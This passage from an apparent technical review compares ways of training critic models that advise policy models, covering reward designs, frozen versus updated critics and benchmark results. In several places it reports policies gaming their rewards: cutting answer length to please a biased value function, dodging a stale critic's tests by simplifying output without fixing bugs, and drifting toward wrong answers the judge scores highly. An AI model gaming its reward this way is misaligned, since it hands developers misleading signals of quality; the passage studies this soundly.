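| First answer to revision | Revision is right | Change in correctness | Extra credit for corrections |
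|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right to right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | -1 | 0 |
| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CTRL uses the first reward and Retroformer the second. The two rewards give the same advantages when every critique in a GRPO group concerns the same first answer, as in CTRL, because subtracting that answer's score lowers all the rewards equally.

Critics trained with the first two rewards caused fewer right answers to become wrong, but they encouraged the policy to keep its answers and corrected few errors. The critic trained with the third reward corrected more errors but still led the policy to abandon right answers. Each reward made the critic better at judging either right or wrong first answers and worse at judging the other kind.

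A small calculation shows how the rewards could lead to these habits. Suppose the policy keeps its answer whenever the critic approves. When the critic objects, the policy keeps half of its right answers and fixes one in five of its wrong ones. Let $q$ be the critic's estimated probability that the first answer is right. Under the first reward, approving earns $q$ on average and objecting earns $0.5q + 0.2(1-q)$. Objecting is better only when $q$ is below 2/7, so the critic should approve unless it is at least 71% sure that the answer is wrong. The second reward gives the same threshold. Under the third, approving earns $0.2q$ and objecting earns $0.1q + 0.2(1-q)$, so objecting is better whenever $q$ is below 2/3, and the critic objects to many answers that it considers probably right.

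On these numbers, the timid critic's behavior makes sense. Its reward is the accuracy of the revision, and for a critic that judges poorly, approval is often the safest way to protect that accuracy. Training should improve its judgment, but the rewards in the bottom row of the table do little to help. If the policy can't repair a wrong answer, the critic gets 0 whether it correctly rejects the answer or approves it. Xi and colleagues also suspect that the rewards fail because they depend on the policy's answers and leave out discriminability.

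*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026) instead trains the policy to handle criticism, with rewards based on the same four outcomes. The policy gets 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, -1 for abandoning a right one and -0.1 for staying wrong. The difference in reward between ending up right and ending up wrong is therefore larger when the first answer was right (1.6) than when it was wrong (1.1). The criticism comes from templates that challenge the answer, support it or ask for a check. The templates contain no information about the problem, so the policy has to decide from its own reasoning whether to change its answer.

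### Learning to judge before learning to help

Critique-RL adds a direct reward for discriminability. The critic gives a verdict on each step and on the final answer, and $r_{\mathrm{dis}}$ is 1 if the final verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 otherwise. In the first stage, this is the only reward:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\mathrm{dis}}(x,y_0,c)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}} \,\|\, \pi_\phi\big)$$

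Here $\pi_\phi$ is the critic in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the critic after supervised fine-tuning. The second stage starts from the resulting critic, $\pi_{\mathrm{I}}$, and adds $r_{\mathrm{refine}}$, which is 1 if the revision is right:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\mathrm{refine}}(x,y_1) + \beta_1\, r_{\mathrm{dis}}(x,y_0,c)\big] - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{I}} \,\|\, \pi_\phi\big)$$

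A critic that correctly rejects an answer the policy can't fix now receives a reward of $\beta_1$ instead of zero. The last term keeps the critic close to the good judge that the first stage produced. The paper gives $\beta_1$ as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so it is unclear how much weight the reward gives the verdict.

The policy and critic start from the same base model. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on about 22,000 solutions and 12,000 revisions, so that it would follow critiques, and then kept it fixed. They trained the critic for 500 steps in each stage. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy after revision on three mathematics datasets was:

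| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer only) | 45.74% | 75.66% | 63.39% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.84% | 78.77% | 59.45% | 67.59% |
| Retroformer's method | 52.34% | 80.82% | 63.39% | 68.03% |
| CTRL's method | 53.86% | 81.35% | 64.96% | 71.42% |
| Critique-RL | 58.40% | 87.72% | 65.75% | 85.20% |

The paper's headline gain of 9.02 points is the average difference between the first and last rows. On two datasets outside the training data, the average gain was 5.70 points. Both figures compare a policy that answers once with a system that writes an answer, a critique and a revision, so they include any benefit of a second attempt. Comparing Critique-RL with CTRL's method in the same loop gives a better measure of the new reward's effect, with gains of 3.9 and about 2.5 points.

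The policy never trains on the revisions, so its first answers are no better than before, and getting the improvement requires running the critic too. Critique-RL still beat the other critics when an answer key, instead of the critic, chose which answers to revise, so its advice had improved as well as its judgments.

The discrimination reward seems to matter more than the order of the stages. With the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, the full method reached 48.6%. Skipping the first stage gave 47.6%, while removing the discrimination reward and the KL term from the second gave 47.3%. Xi and colleagues also tried the other two outcome rewards in the second stage and got 48.2% and 47.7%, so the choice among the three outcome rewards made little difference once the critic was rewarded directly for accurate judgments. The differences on AQuA were larger, but its test set has only 254 questions,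 so three percentage points correspond to about eight answers.

Tang and colleagues reached a similar design independently. Their critic earns 1 for a correct verdict. In the second phase, if it correctly rejects a wrong answer, it also earns the fraction of eight revisions that are correct, so correct revisions can't make up for a wrong verdict. They began with verdicts alone mainly to save the compute needed to generate revisions. On AIME 2025, this first phase raised the Qwen critic's accuracy after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%. Further training brought it to 19.6% with the verdict reward alone and 21.2% with both rewards.

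Surprisingly, reinforcement learning on verdicts helped revisions, although supervised fine-tuning on verdict-checked critiques had not. One likely reason is that the critic began to reason at greater length, with its average output growing from about 500 tokens to 3,500 from the start to the end of reinforcement learning. For the stronger DeepSeek-based policy, adding the revision reward raised the AIME 2025 score from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered the other two mathematics scores.

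In another experiment in *Critique-RL*, much of the improvement after revision may have come from giving the policy another attempt rather than from the critique. The policy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, got 21.6% of its first answers right on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems. With a critic trained only by supervised fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 29.8% after revision, even though the critic's verdicts were correct just 24.4% of the time, little better than if it had approved every answer. Training the critic with Critique-RL more than doubled the share of correct verdicts, to 51.1%, but accuracy after revision reached only 30.4%.

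### When there is no answer key

Essays and stories have no answer key, so the reward has to come from people or a model that stands in for them. Xi and colleagues tested their method on news summaries, using a reward model to score them. Their method raised the average score from 19.69 to 20.81, while an untrained critic raised it to 19.94. However, they used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so the result doesn't rule out over-optimization.

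An alternative is to ask a judge model whether each revision is better than the first answer. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, generated five revisions from each critique. They scored each revision 1 if the judge preferred it to the first answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it was worse, and used the average as the critique's reward. They compared this with training on the same judge's direct preferences between critiques. Over five kinds of task, GPT-4 preferred the revisions to the first answers 70.8% of the time with an untrained Llama-2-7B critic, 72.3% after training on preferences between critiques, and 81.1% after training with the revision-based reward. The two training methods also used different loss functions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

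This reward counts small and large improvements alike. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which updates the critic and policy together, gives more weight to an improvement when the first attempt was already close to the maximum score, because the remaining flaws are harder to find.

A more basic problem is that a capable policy can improve an essay without useful advice, and a vague critique then gets the credit. The opposite can also happen, when the critique is sound but the policy can't carry it out. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, examined how much a critique's value depends on the policy that reads it. They ran two comparisons on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. One replaced a small critic with a larger one and kept the policy and first answer fixed. The other kept the critique and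 first answer fixed and replaced the model that wrote the revision. The ranges cover several pairs of Qwen and Llama models, on a 10-point scale:

| Replacement | Critique quality | How closely the revision follows the critique | Gain in writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same policy | +0.10 to +0.33 | -0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger policy, same critique | No change | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

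A judge model that didn't see the revisions rated the larger critics' critiques higher, but the same policy followed them no more closely and improved only slightly more. In one example, the policy, Qwen3-8B, was revising a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was supposed to shape the conflict and themes. An 8-billion-parameter critic recommended adding a former rival and a stronger mentor, and the policy added both. A 32-billion-parameter critic recommended a redesign that would connect the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. The policy inserted a few symbols but never connected the rival to the climax. The judge had rated the second critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the revision scored only 3.50 for how closely it followed the critique, against 8.75 for the first. Kim and colleagues selected this example to illustrate the pattern, so it doesn't show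 how common such failures are.

Both rows need qualification. The largest gain from a bigger critic, 0.15, equals 1.5 points on the 100-point scale that Kim and colleagues use for their main results, and several differences in those results are smaller than that. The second row probably overstates the value of a policy that can use advice, since a larger model would also revise better without any critique.

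### Judging the critique and the revision together

Kim and colleagues designed a reward called TAISCORE to give credit only when the critique caused the improvement. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, reads the prompt, first answer, critique and revision. It rates four things from 1 to 10:

- whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness that the policy can fix
- whether the revision follows the critique
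- whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique discussed
- whether the critique and revision stay faithful to the prompt

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. Its instructions call for a low score if the answer improved for reasons unrelated to the critique. The four ratings make the judge consider each issue before scoring, but no formula combines them into the score, so the reward still depends on the judge's assessment of whether the critique caused the improvement.

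The critic, a Qwen3-8B model, is trained with GRPO. It writes four critiques of the same first answer, and the policy, another Qwen3-8B, writes a revision from each. The prompt, first answer and policy are the same throughout the group, so differences between the judge's scores can't come from an easier prompt or a better policy. They can still come from chance variation between revisions, because each critique gets only one revision.

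The policy learns by DPO. The critic and policy produce one revision for each prompt in a new set, and a judge that can't see the critique compares each revision with the first answer. If the judge prefers the revision, the pair becomes training data, with the revision as the preferred answer to the original prompt. Through this step, which Critique-RL lacks, the policy learns to write the better version as its first answer, so users don't need the critic.

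Kim and colleagues compared several sources of critiques, with the same number of DPO pairs in each case. The WritingBench scores are for the policy's own answers after training, without a critic:

| Source of the critiques | WritingBench | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 72.33 | |
| Frozen gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 | +3.08 |
| 8B critic, reward for critique quality alone | 75.18 | +2.85 |
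| 8B critic, reward for a better revision | 75.63 | +3.30 |
| 8B critic, TAISCORE | 75.96 | +3.63 |
| 8B critic, TAISCORE, alternating updates | 76.72 | +4.39 |

An untrained critic already provides 70% of the largest gain. That critic is 15 times the size of the trained one, so matching it with an 8-billion-parameter model is still useful to a developer who has to generate many critiques. But the table has no row for an untrained 8-billion-parameter critic, so it doesn't show how much training improved that model.

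The selection of DPO pairs probably explains part of the untrained critic's success. A weak critic produces more bad revisions, but the judge removes them before the policy is trained on them. When Kim and colleagues scored every revision before training the policy, the average improvement was 1.49 points with the frozen critic and 2.78 with the TAISCORE critic, a difference of 1.29. After DPO, the resulting policies differed by only 0.55 points. The content of the critiques still mattered, since swapping them between prompts removed most of the direct improvement.

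The differences between the rewards are small, and the reported standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.14 aren't enough to tell which reward is best. These deviations come from three sets of answers by the same trained policy, so they leave out variation between training runs. The untrained policy, frozen critic, TAISCORE critic and alternating version ranked in the same order on the paper's other measures of long-form writing and research reports.

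Human readers saw larger differences than the scores suggest. Three university students compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which policy wrote them, and Kim and colleagues counted the majority choice:

| Comparison | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAISCORE or the untrained policy | 42 | 5 | 3 |
| TAISCORE or the frozen 120B critic | 35 | 7 | 7 |
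| Alternating updates or TAISCORE alone | 36 | 8 | 5 |

Results this lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 50 prompts. They are good evidence that people prefer these particular policies, but each method is represented by only one trained policy.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the reward reflects only one judge's preferences. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same instructions and 800 critique-and-revision examples, four for each of 200 prompts. The two judges agreed on the best of the four for 89.5% of prompts, but when a judge gave several examples the same top score, any overlap counted as agreement. A more informative measure is that they agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that neither judge scored as a tie, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both models could still make the same mistakes about when a critique caused an improvement, and the human evaluation would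 not reveal this because it tested only the final answers.

People could provide this reward themselves, but the training used 6,000 prompts with four critiques each. They would need to make at least 24,000 judgements, reading two long drafts and a critique for each. It would be more practical for people to judge a sample, which developers could then use to train or check the judge model.

### Critics trained for a particular policy

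If a critique is useful only when the policy can act on it, a critic should do best with the policy it trained with. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same Qwen3-8B starting point, each with a different policy writing the revisions. They then used all three to train a Qwen3-8B policy:

| Policy that revised during critic training | Final WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the same as the target | 75.96 |
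| Qwen3-4B | 75.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 |

The matched critic did best, and the other two did worse than the frozen 120B critic, which scored 75.41. But both mismatched policies were smaller than the target. The critics trained with them may have learned to request only simple changes, or a weaker policy may provide a poorer training signal. Training a critic with a policy larger than Qwen3-8B would help separate the benefit of a match from the benefit of a capable policy.

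Evidence from programming and mathematics suggests that a critic can help a policy it didn't train with. CTRL's critic trained with Qwen2.5-Coder and improved GPT-4o's code. Critique-RL's 7-billion-parameter critic raised a 72-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on MATH-500 from 79.1% to 80.3%, a much smaller gain than for the policy it trained with. A critique that identifies a wrong step in a proof may be useful to any policy able to redo the step, whereas the usefulness of advice about a story depends more on how much of the story the policy can rewrite successfully.

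A policy also changes as it trains, so a critic that once matched it may stop doing so. For this reason, TAISCORE has an alternating version. In each of three rounds, Kim and colleagues trained the critic on 2,000 prompts with the current policy, then trained the policy on 2,000 pairs with the updated critic. The single-stage version used the same totals, 6,000 prompts and 6,000 pairs, but trained each model once. The alternating version scored 76.72 on WritingBench, compared with 75.96 for the single-stage version.

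This extra 0.76 points may come from fresh training pairs rather than from updating the critic. The single-stage policy trained only on pairs from its original version, while the alternating policy trained on new pairs from its current version in the second and third rounds. Lanchantin and colleagues found that fresh answers can improve DPO even when the reward source never changes. Training on three rounds of fresh pairs with a critic frozen after the first round would show how much of the gain depends on updating the critic, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

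## Updating the critic as the policy changes

A stale critic is one whose advice no longer fits the errors the policy now makes. Kim and colleagues alternated critic and policy training to prevent this. The case for expecting a frozen critic to go stale has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training changes which errors the policy makes most often.
2. The frozen critic learned from the policy's earlier errors.
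3. Its advice therefore loses value as training continues.

Suppose the policy at first writes code that deletes expired sessions from a list while looping over it, which can skip items. A critic trained on those answers learns to warn about skipped items. Later the policy always builds a new list, but it wrongly keeps sessions that expire at exactly the current second. The warning about skipped items is now redundant, and the critic may miss the new bug because its training data contained no similar bug.

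The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that skill at finding the old errors doesn't carry over to the new ones. A frozen critic still receives every new answer as input, and a capable language model can review code unlike anything in its critic training. For example, CTRL's critic improved programs written by GPT-4o, a policy it never trained with. Some advice may even become more useful as the policy improves, because the policy can then carry out suggestions that were once too hard for it. The premises therefore make staleness plausible, but only experiments can show how much harm it does.

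### How ECHO trains both models

*No More Stale Feedback*, from January 2026, introduced ECHO, which updates the critic and the policy together at every training step. Both start from the same model, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen2.5-7B. Rewards come from the official scoring of four environments. WebShop, a simulated shopping site, scores how well a purchase matches the request. ALFWorld scores household tasks as done or not done. SciWorld simulates science experiments and gives partial credit for completing the main steps in order. DeepSearch has questions that take several rounds of searching and compares the answers with a key.

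Each training step has four stages:

1. The policy makes one attempt at a task, and the environment scores it.
2. The critic reads the task, the attempt and the score, and writes eight separate critiques.
3. The policy makes eight new attempts, each after reading the task and one of the critiques.
4. The environment scores the new attempts. GRPO compares the eight scores to update the policy, and compares the rewards of the eight critiques to update the critic.

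The critiques resemble Reflexion's notes more than a code review. The critic's instructions allow one or two brief suggestions about general strategy and forbid references to details of the attempt. The policy then restarts the task with the critique in its input, but without its first attempt.

The policy learns only from the eight advised attempts, so any improvement in its unadvised attempts has to come from generalization. The paper doesn't state whether the policy was tested with or without a critique. The two scores could differ greatly, since Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two turns improved the first answer only slightly.

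### A reward for the last few points

Retroformer's reward was the change in score, $s_r - s_o$, where $s_o$ is the score of the original attempt and $s_r$ the score of the new one. *No More Stale Feedback* instead gives each small improvement a weight that grows with the score $s$ at which it happens, so that late progress counts for more:

$$\omega(s) = \frac{1}{1-s+\eta}$$

The constant $\eta$, set to 0.1, keeps the weight finite at a perfect score. The weight is 0.91 at a score of 0 and 10 at a score of 1. Adding up the weighted improvements between the two scores gives the critic's reward:

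$$r_c = \int_{s_o}^{s_r} \frac{ds}{1-s+\eta} = \ln\left(\frac{1-s_o+\eta}{1-s_r+\eta}\right)$$

A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 receives a reward of $\ln(1.00/0.95)$, or about 0.05, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 receives $\ln(0.20/0.15)$, or about 0.29. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 receives about −0.29. Two partial improvements receive the same total reward as a single improvement over the same range.

GRPO cancels part of this effect, as it does with Retroformer's reward. All eight critiques share the term $\ln(1-s_o+\eta)$, which drops out of the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation then puts every group's advantages on the same scale, so critiques of a nearly perfect attempt don't receive larger updates than critiques of a poor one.

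ECHO's reward can still change the spacing of advantages within a group. Suppose three new attempts score 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. If the reward were simply the change in score, the critiques would get advantages of -1.22, 0 and +1.22. With ECHO's reward they get -1.00, -0.37 and +1.37, so training discourages the critique behind the 0.6 attempt and gives more credit to the one that led to a perfect attempt. When scores take only two values, as in ALFWorld, the two rewards give identical advantages.

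The paper therefore compared them only in WebShop and SciWorld. Switching to the simple change in score lowered Qwen3-4B's results by 3.3 points in WebShop and 4.3 in SciWorld, and Qwen2.5-7B's by 3.2 and 2.0. If these differences are real, they come from favouring the critiques behind the best attempts in each group.

### What happened when ECHO's critic stayed frozen

*No More Stale Feedback* compares ECHO with plain GRPO, which has no critic, and with a version of ECHO that never updates the critic:

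| Base model and environment | GRPO | Frozen critic | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, SciWorld | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepSearch | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 83.55 | 84.99 | 89.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 89.50 | 92.50 | 93.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciWorld | 81.24 | 72.19 | 85.63 |
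| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSearch | 42.25 | 42.50 | 46.75 |

ECHO beat GRPO in all eight comparisons, by 3.7 to 14 points. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied between training runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. ECHO also beat LUFFY, which gives the policy a teacher's correct solutions, by 77.85 to 65.18 on average, but this is weak evidence for ECHO because LUFFY did worse than plain GRPO here.

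On SciWorld, using a frozen critic instead of no critic lowered the score by about 11 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. On ALFWorld, it lowered the smaller model's score by 1.75 points compared with GRPO but raised the larger model's by 3. Elsewhere the frozen critic did slightly better than GRPO, and on DeepSearch with Qwen3-4B it provided half of ECHO's gain. The paper reports that freezing the critic lowered the smaller model's average score by 9.25 points, but the four pairs of scores imply 8.31.

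The paper attributes these losses to staleness, but it describes no critic training before the joint run, so the frozen critic seems to be the untrained Qwen model the policy started from. Such a critic would never have learned from the policy's early errors, so the second premise of the staleness argument doesn't apply to it. The ablation measures the benefit of training a critic at all, and staleness may account for only part of that benefit.

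Lack of training alone could explain the SciWorld result. Without training, Qwen3-4B scores 4.5 on SciWorld and Qwen2.5-7B scores 1.5, so a critic made from either model probably knows little about running the experiments. SciWorld also gives a failing score when the agent does a main step out of order, so bad advice about strategy can make the agent fail.

The training curves provide better evidence of staleness. On WebShop, the run with the frozen critic did well at first, then slowed and was overtaken by ECHO, as one would expect if the critic's general advice helped the policy early in training and then became redundant. On ALFWorld and SciWorld, ECHO stayed close to GRPO early on and pulled ahead from the middle of training. That could mean the updated critic kept up with new errors, or just that it needed time to learn the task.

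To separate these explanations, researchers could train both models halfway, then split the run into two copies, freezing the critic in one and continuing to update it in the other. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison without training any weights. Its system rewrites the prompts, tools and memory around a fixed model, guided by a list of criteria drawn from the agent's failures. The agent solved 44.4% of unseen tasks on average when the initial list was kept throughout, compared with 45.8% with no list and 53.7% with a list that changed after every round.

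The initial list did come from early failures, so this is a closer test of the staleness argument. The effect of the outdated list varied by task, which the average doesn't show. It beat having no list on three of the five kinds of task, including information retrieval (29.2% against 23.1%), but did much worse than no list on knowledge work (34% against 44%) and writing code (57.0% against 65.1%). The updated list did best on all five.

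### Changing errors and finer critiques

*No More Stale Feedback* also tested the first premise, that the policy's errors change. The researchers ran three neighbouring checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, from the early, middle and late parts of training, on the same held-out tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a short diagnosis of each failure. The researchers then converted the diagnoses to vectors and plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar items near one another on a two-dimensional map.

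On WebShop and DeepSearch, each phase's failures formed compact clusters that moved between phases. On ALFWorld and SciWorld, the failures were more scattered and overlapped from phase to phase, although their densest regions still moved. The errors clearly changed, but the plots can't show by how much because distances on a t-SNE map are unreliable.

Freezing the critic reduced performance most on SciWorld, by 13 to 14 points compared with ECHO, even though many early failures persisted there. If staleness caused most of the damage, the drop should have been largest where errors changed most. The result fits better with an untrained critic that lacked knowledge of the environment from the start than with one that became outdated as the policy changed.

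The updated critic's advice changed as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted its critiques by how specific they were, and separately judged whether the next attempt had fixed the problem that the critique named:

| | WebShop, early | WebShop, late | SciWorld, early | SciWorld, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General guidance | 62% | 9% | 69% | 12% |
| Correction to a subtask or line of reasoning | 24% | 49% | 21% | 42% |
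| A precise error or decision | 13% | 42% | 10% | 47% |
| Next attempt fixed the problem | 75% | 95% | 75% | 90% |

The researchers read some of the attempts and found that the early policy struggled with basic interaction and the critic mostly explained procedure. Later critiques dealt with planning and subtler reasoning errors.

These figures describe only the critic that kept training. A frozen critic's comments on the later attempts might also have become more specific, because those attempts had fewer basic faults. Sorting a frozen critic's comments on the same attempts would show how much of the shift came from training the critic. The last row is ambiguous in a similar way, because the policy was also learning to follow critiques.

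### A critic that looks for the likeliest failure

A critic can also become outdated because the policy adapts to it. If the critic checks for the same few faults every time, the policy can learn to avoid those and keep making others. *RLAC* (2025) treats training as a contest in which the critic has to keep finding new faults. The critic names one point on which the answer is likely to fail, such as a particular fact in a biography of Michael Jackson, and an outside validator checks that point. The critic wins if the answer fails the check, and the policy wins if it passes.

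The idea comes from rewriting what it means for an answer to be fully correct. Let $R(x,y,c)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets requirement $c$, and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is correct only if it meets every requirement, so its overall score is the lowest of the individual ones:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{c}\, R(x,y,c)\Big]$$

Nobody can check every possible input to a program, so RLAC uses a critic $\kappa$ to search for the requirement that fails:

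$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi,\;c\sim\kappa(x,y)}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

The two objectives agree only if the critic finds a failure whenever one exists. A weaker critic misses some failures, so the policy gets credit for answers that contain them. Both models train with DPO, the policy on pairs of answers in which one passed its check and the other failed, and the critic on pairs of proposals in which only one exposed a real failure.

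In the biography task, the validator checked facts against Wikipedia. A Qwen3-8B policy trained with RLAC got 88.9% of its facts right in eight-sentence biographies, up from 65.3% before training. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. A policy trained against a fixed reward model reached 72.3%.

*RLAC* also tested a frozen critic and a validator that gave random verdicts, both with Qwen3-4B:

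| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Updated critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

The policy trained with the frozen critic had the highest share of correct facts because it wrote less. The policy trained with the updated critic included about four more correct facts and one more incorrect one, which most readers of a biography would probably prefer. The frozen critic also became worse at finding errors. Before long, 81% of the facts it challenged were correct, compared with about 60% for the updated critic by the sixteenth round.

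The clearest evidence of a frozen critic's decline comes from programming. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. Fewer bugs in the policy's code are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the policy trained with the frozen critic solved only one more of the 164 problems in the HumanEval programming benchmark than it had before training. The frozen critic's test cases had become minor variations on earlier ones, and the policy avoided them by simplifying its output instead of fixing its bugs.

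The final policy trained with the updated critic solved 153 HumanEval problems, only two more than the one trained with the frozen critic. RLAC's frozen critic was an untrained model, like ECHO's, but its hit rate over time shows that it became less useful. ECHO's final scores can't show such a decline.

### Alternating updates and periodic copies

The policy and critic can also be updated at different rates. *RL Tango* (2025) updates the critic once for every three updates of the policy, because the policy learns more slowly. Its critic reads a solution to a mathematics problem, labels each step correct or incorrect, and gives an overall verdict. The critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict agrees with the answer key, plus a smaller reward for following the required format, so nobody has to label individual steps to train it.

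The policy receives one reward from the answer key and another from the critic's step labels, but never receives the critique itself as input. Each of the $K$ steps in a solution contributes $+1/K$ or $-1/K$. If the critic rejects only the last step of a four-step solution, the first three steps get $+1/4$ each and the last gets $-1/4$. With GRPO, the step labels initially count for 10% of the advantage, and their weight then shrinks to 0.1%. The critic therefore has the most influence when the policy needs guidance, and the policy has less opportunity to exploit the critic's errors later.

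A critic trained on the policy's own output can go wrong early on. In *RL Tango*, most of the first solutions were incorrect, so the critic quickly learned to reject everything. *RL Tango* corrects this by weighting correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of each. In a batch with 16 correct solutions and 240 incorrect ones, each correct solution counts about 3.9 times as much as an incorrect one. The critic also trains alone for 40 steps before it begins to guide the policy.

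On five sets of competition problems, the average score after 200 policy updates was 46.1% with this method and 37.0% with GRPO using only the answer key. This method matched GRPO's final accuracy after 60 updates, though that count doesn't include the work of running and training the critic.

The researchers froze each model in turn on a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words. With the critic frozen, the policy made no progress for 20 steps. It began to improve once the weight on the critic's labels had fallen, and it finished below plain GRPO. The critic was inaccurate from the start of training, which is when it did the damage, so this is another problem with an untrained critic rather than a stale one. With the policy frozen, the critic improved for a while and then stopped improving, presumably because it saw no new kinds of solution.

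Frequent updates can also change the score the same answer receives from one step to the next. In *AudioRSI*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026) kept the reward steady for a few hundred steps at a time. They trained a model to answer questions about sound recordings and used a copy of that model as the critic. The policy writes eight answers, and the critic compares the reasoning in each answer with that in the other seven, which takes 56 comparisons. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half a win, plus a reward based on the answer key.

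Every 200 steps, the current policy replaces the critic, unless the policy is less accurate than the old critic on a batch of training questions. The critic never trains specifically on judging. The method relies on the assumption that a model that reasons better will also judge reasoning better. Fan and colleagues compared the critic's judgments with those of three people on only four cases and found agreement.

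They tried several intervals and tested each policy on the same audio benchmark:

| Source of the reward for reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (answer key only) | 74.6% |
| Copy refreshed every 50 steps | 74.6% |
| Every 100 steps | 75.6% |
| Every 200 steps | 76.1% |
| Every 500 steps | 76.0% |
| Every 1,000 steps | 75.1% |
| Frozen outside judge | 75.1% |

As the argument predicts, accuracy is highest between very frequent and very rare updates. But accuracy varies by only 1.5 points, each figure comes from a single training run, and Fan and colleagues chose the update interval using the same benchmark that the table reports. The outside judge was a different model, so its lower score doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the critic. A copy of the original policy, frozen from the start, would have given a cleaner comparison.

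### A frozen value function that kept its ranking

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a possible counterexample in *Unlocking the Critic*. Their method, reward-free policy optimization (RFPO), uses a frozen value function as the reward. They first trained a Qwen3-4B policy and a value function with PPO on mathematics problems, with rewards from an answer checker. They then froze the value function from step 800 and used only its predictions to continue training the policy from step 700.

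The raw predictions were unsafe to use because the value function favoured short answers. A policy trained on them cut its answers by 73% within 100 steps. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted an estimate of this bias and turned the result into a pass or a fail:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v(x,y) - b(\ell) > 0.5215 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the value function's prediction at the end of the answer and $b(\ell)$ is the correction for an answer of length $\ell$. The correction and the threshold were set using 512 answers with known results and never changed. With a pass-or-fail reward, the policy gets no extra reward for raising its score further above the threshold.

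After 300 steps, the policy averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained with the answer checker throughout. The value function's accuracy at scoring correct answers above incorrect ones did not decline significantly over 310 steps, even though the policy was changing. A frozen model can therefore keep ranking a later policy's answers well, at least in this setting.

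But the policy had changed little. It started at 40.0% on the test sets, and even full supervision added less than two points. On the training problems, its success rate rose only from about 52% to 53 or 54%. The value function had also trained for 100 steps beyond the starting policy, so its training data already included answers from a slightly later policy.

The ranking measure was also lenient. It pooled answers to different problems, so telling hard problems from easy ones raised the value function's score. Given only the first 256 tokens of each answer, the value function scored 0.958 on this measure, where 0.5 is chance, but 0.526 when ranking attempts at the same problem. With longer extracts it ranked such attempts much better, but a pooled measure could stay high even if that ability declined.

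The threshold went out of date. At first, the share of answers the reward passed was about one percentage point, or slightly less, above the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap had grown to around five points. The policy had moved towards incorrect answers that the value function scored highly, although the overall ranking still looked stable.

In another run, Li and colleagues used a continuous reward instead of pass or fail. The share of answers that the policy finished eventually fell from 36% to 2%, and the value function's ranking accuracy fell from 0.968 to 0.932. Freezing works here only while the policy keeps producing the kinds of answers the value function was trained on.

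RFPO also tests only discriminability, while ECHO's critic has to be helpful as well. New kinds of error could make a critic's suggestions useless while leaving its verdicts accurate. The result is good evidence that not every frozen judge becomes unreliable quickly, but it doesn't show that a frozen critic's advice would stay useful for as long.

### Two models and one flawed reward

Updating the critic helps it track the policy's errors, but the reward defines what counts as an error. *No More Stale Feedback* acknowledges that ECHO trains the critic and the policy on the same external reward, so if that reward is biased, the critic may learn to exploit the bias and pass it on to the policy.

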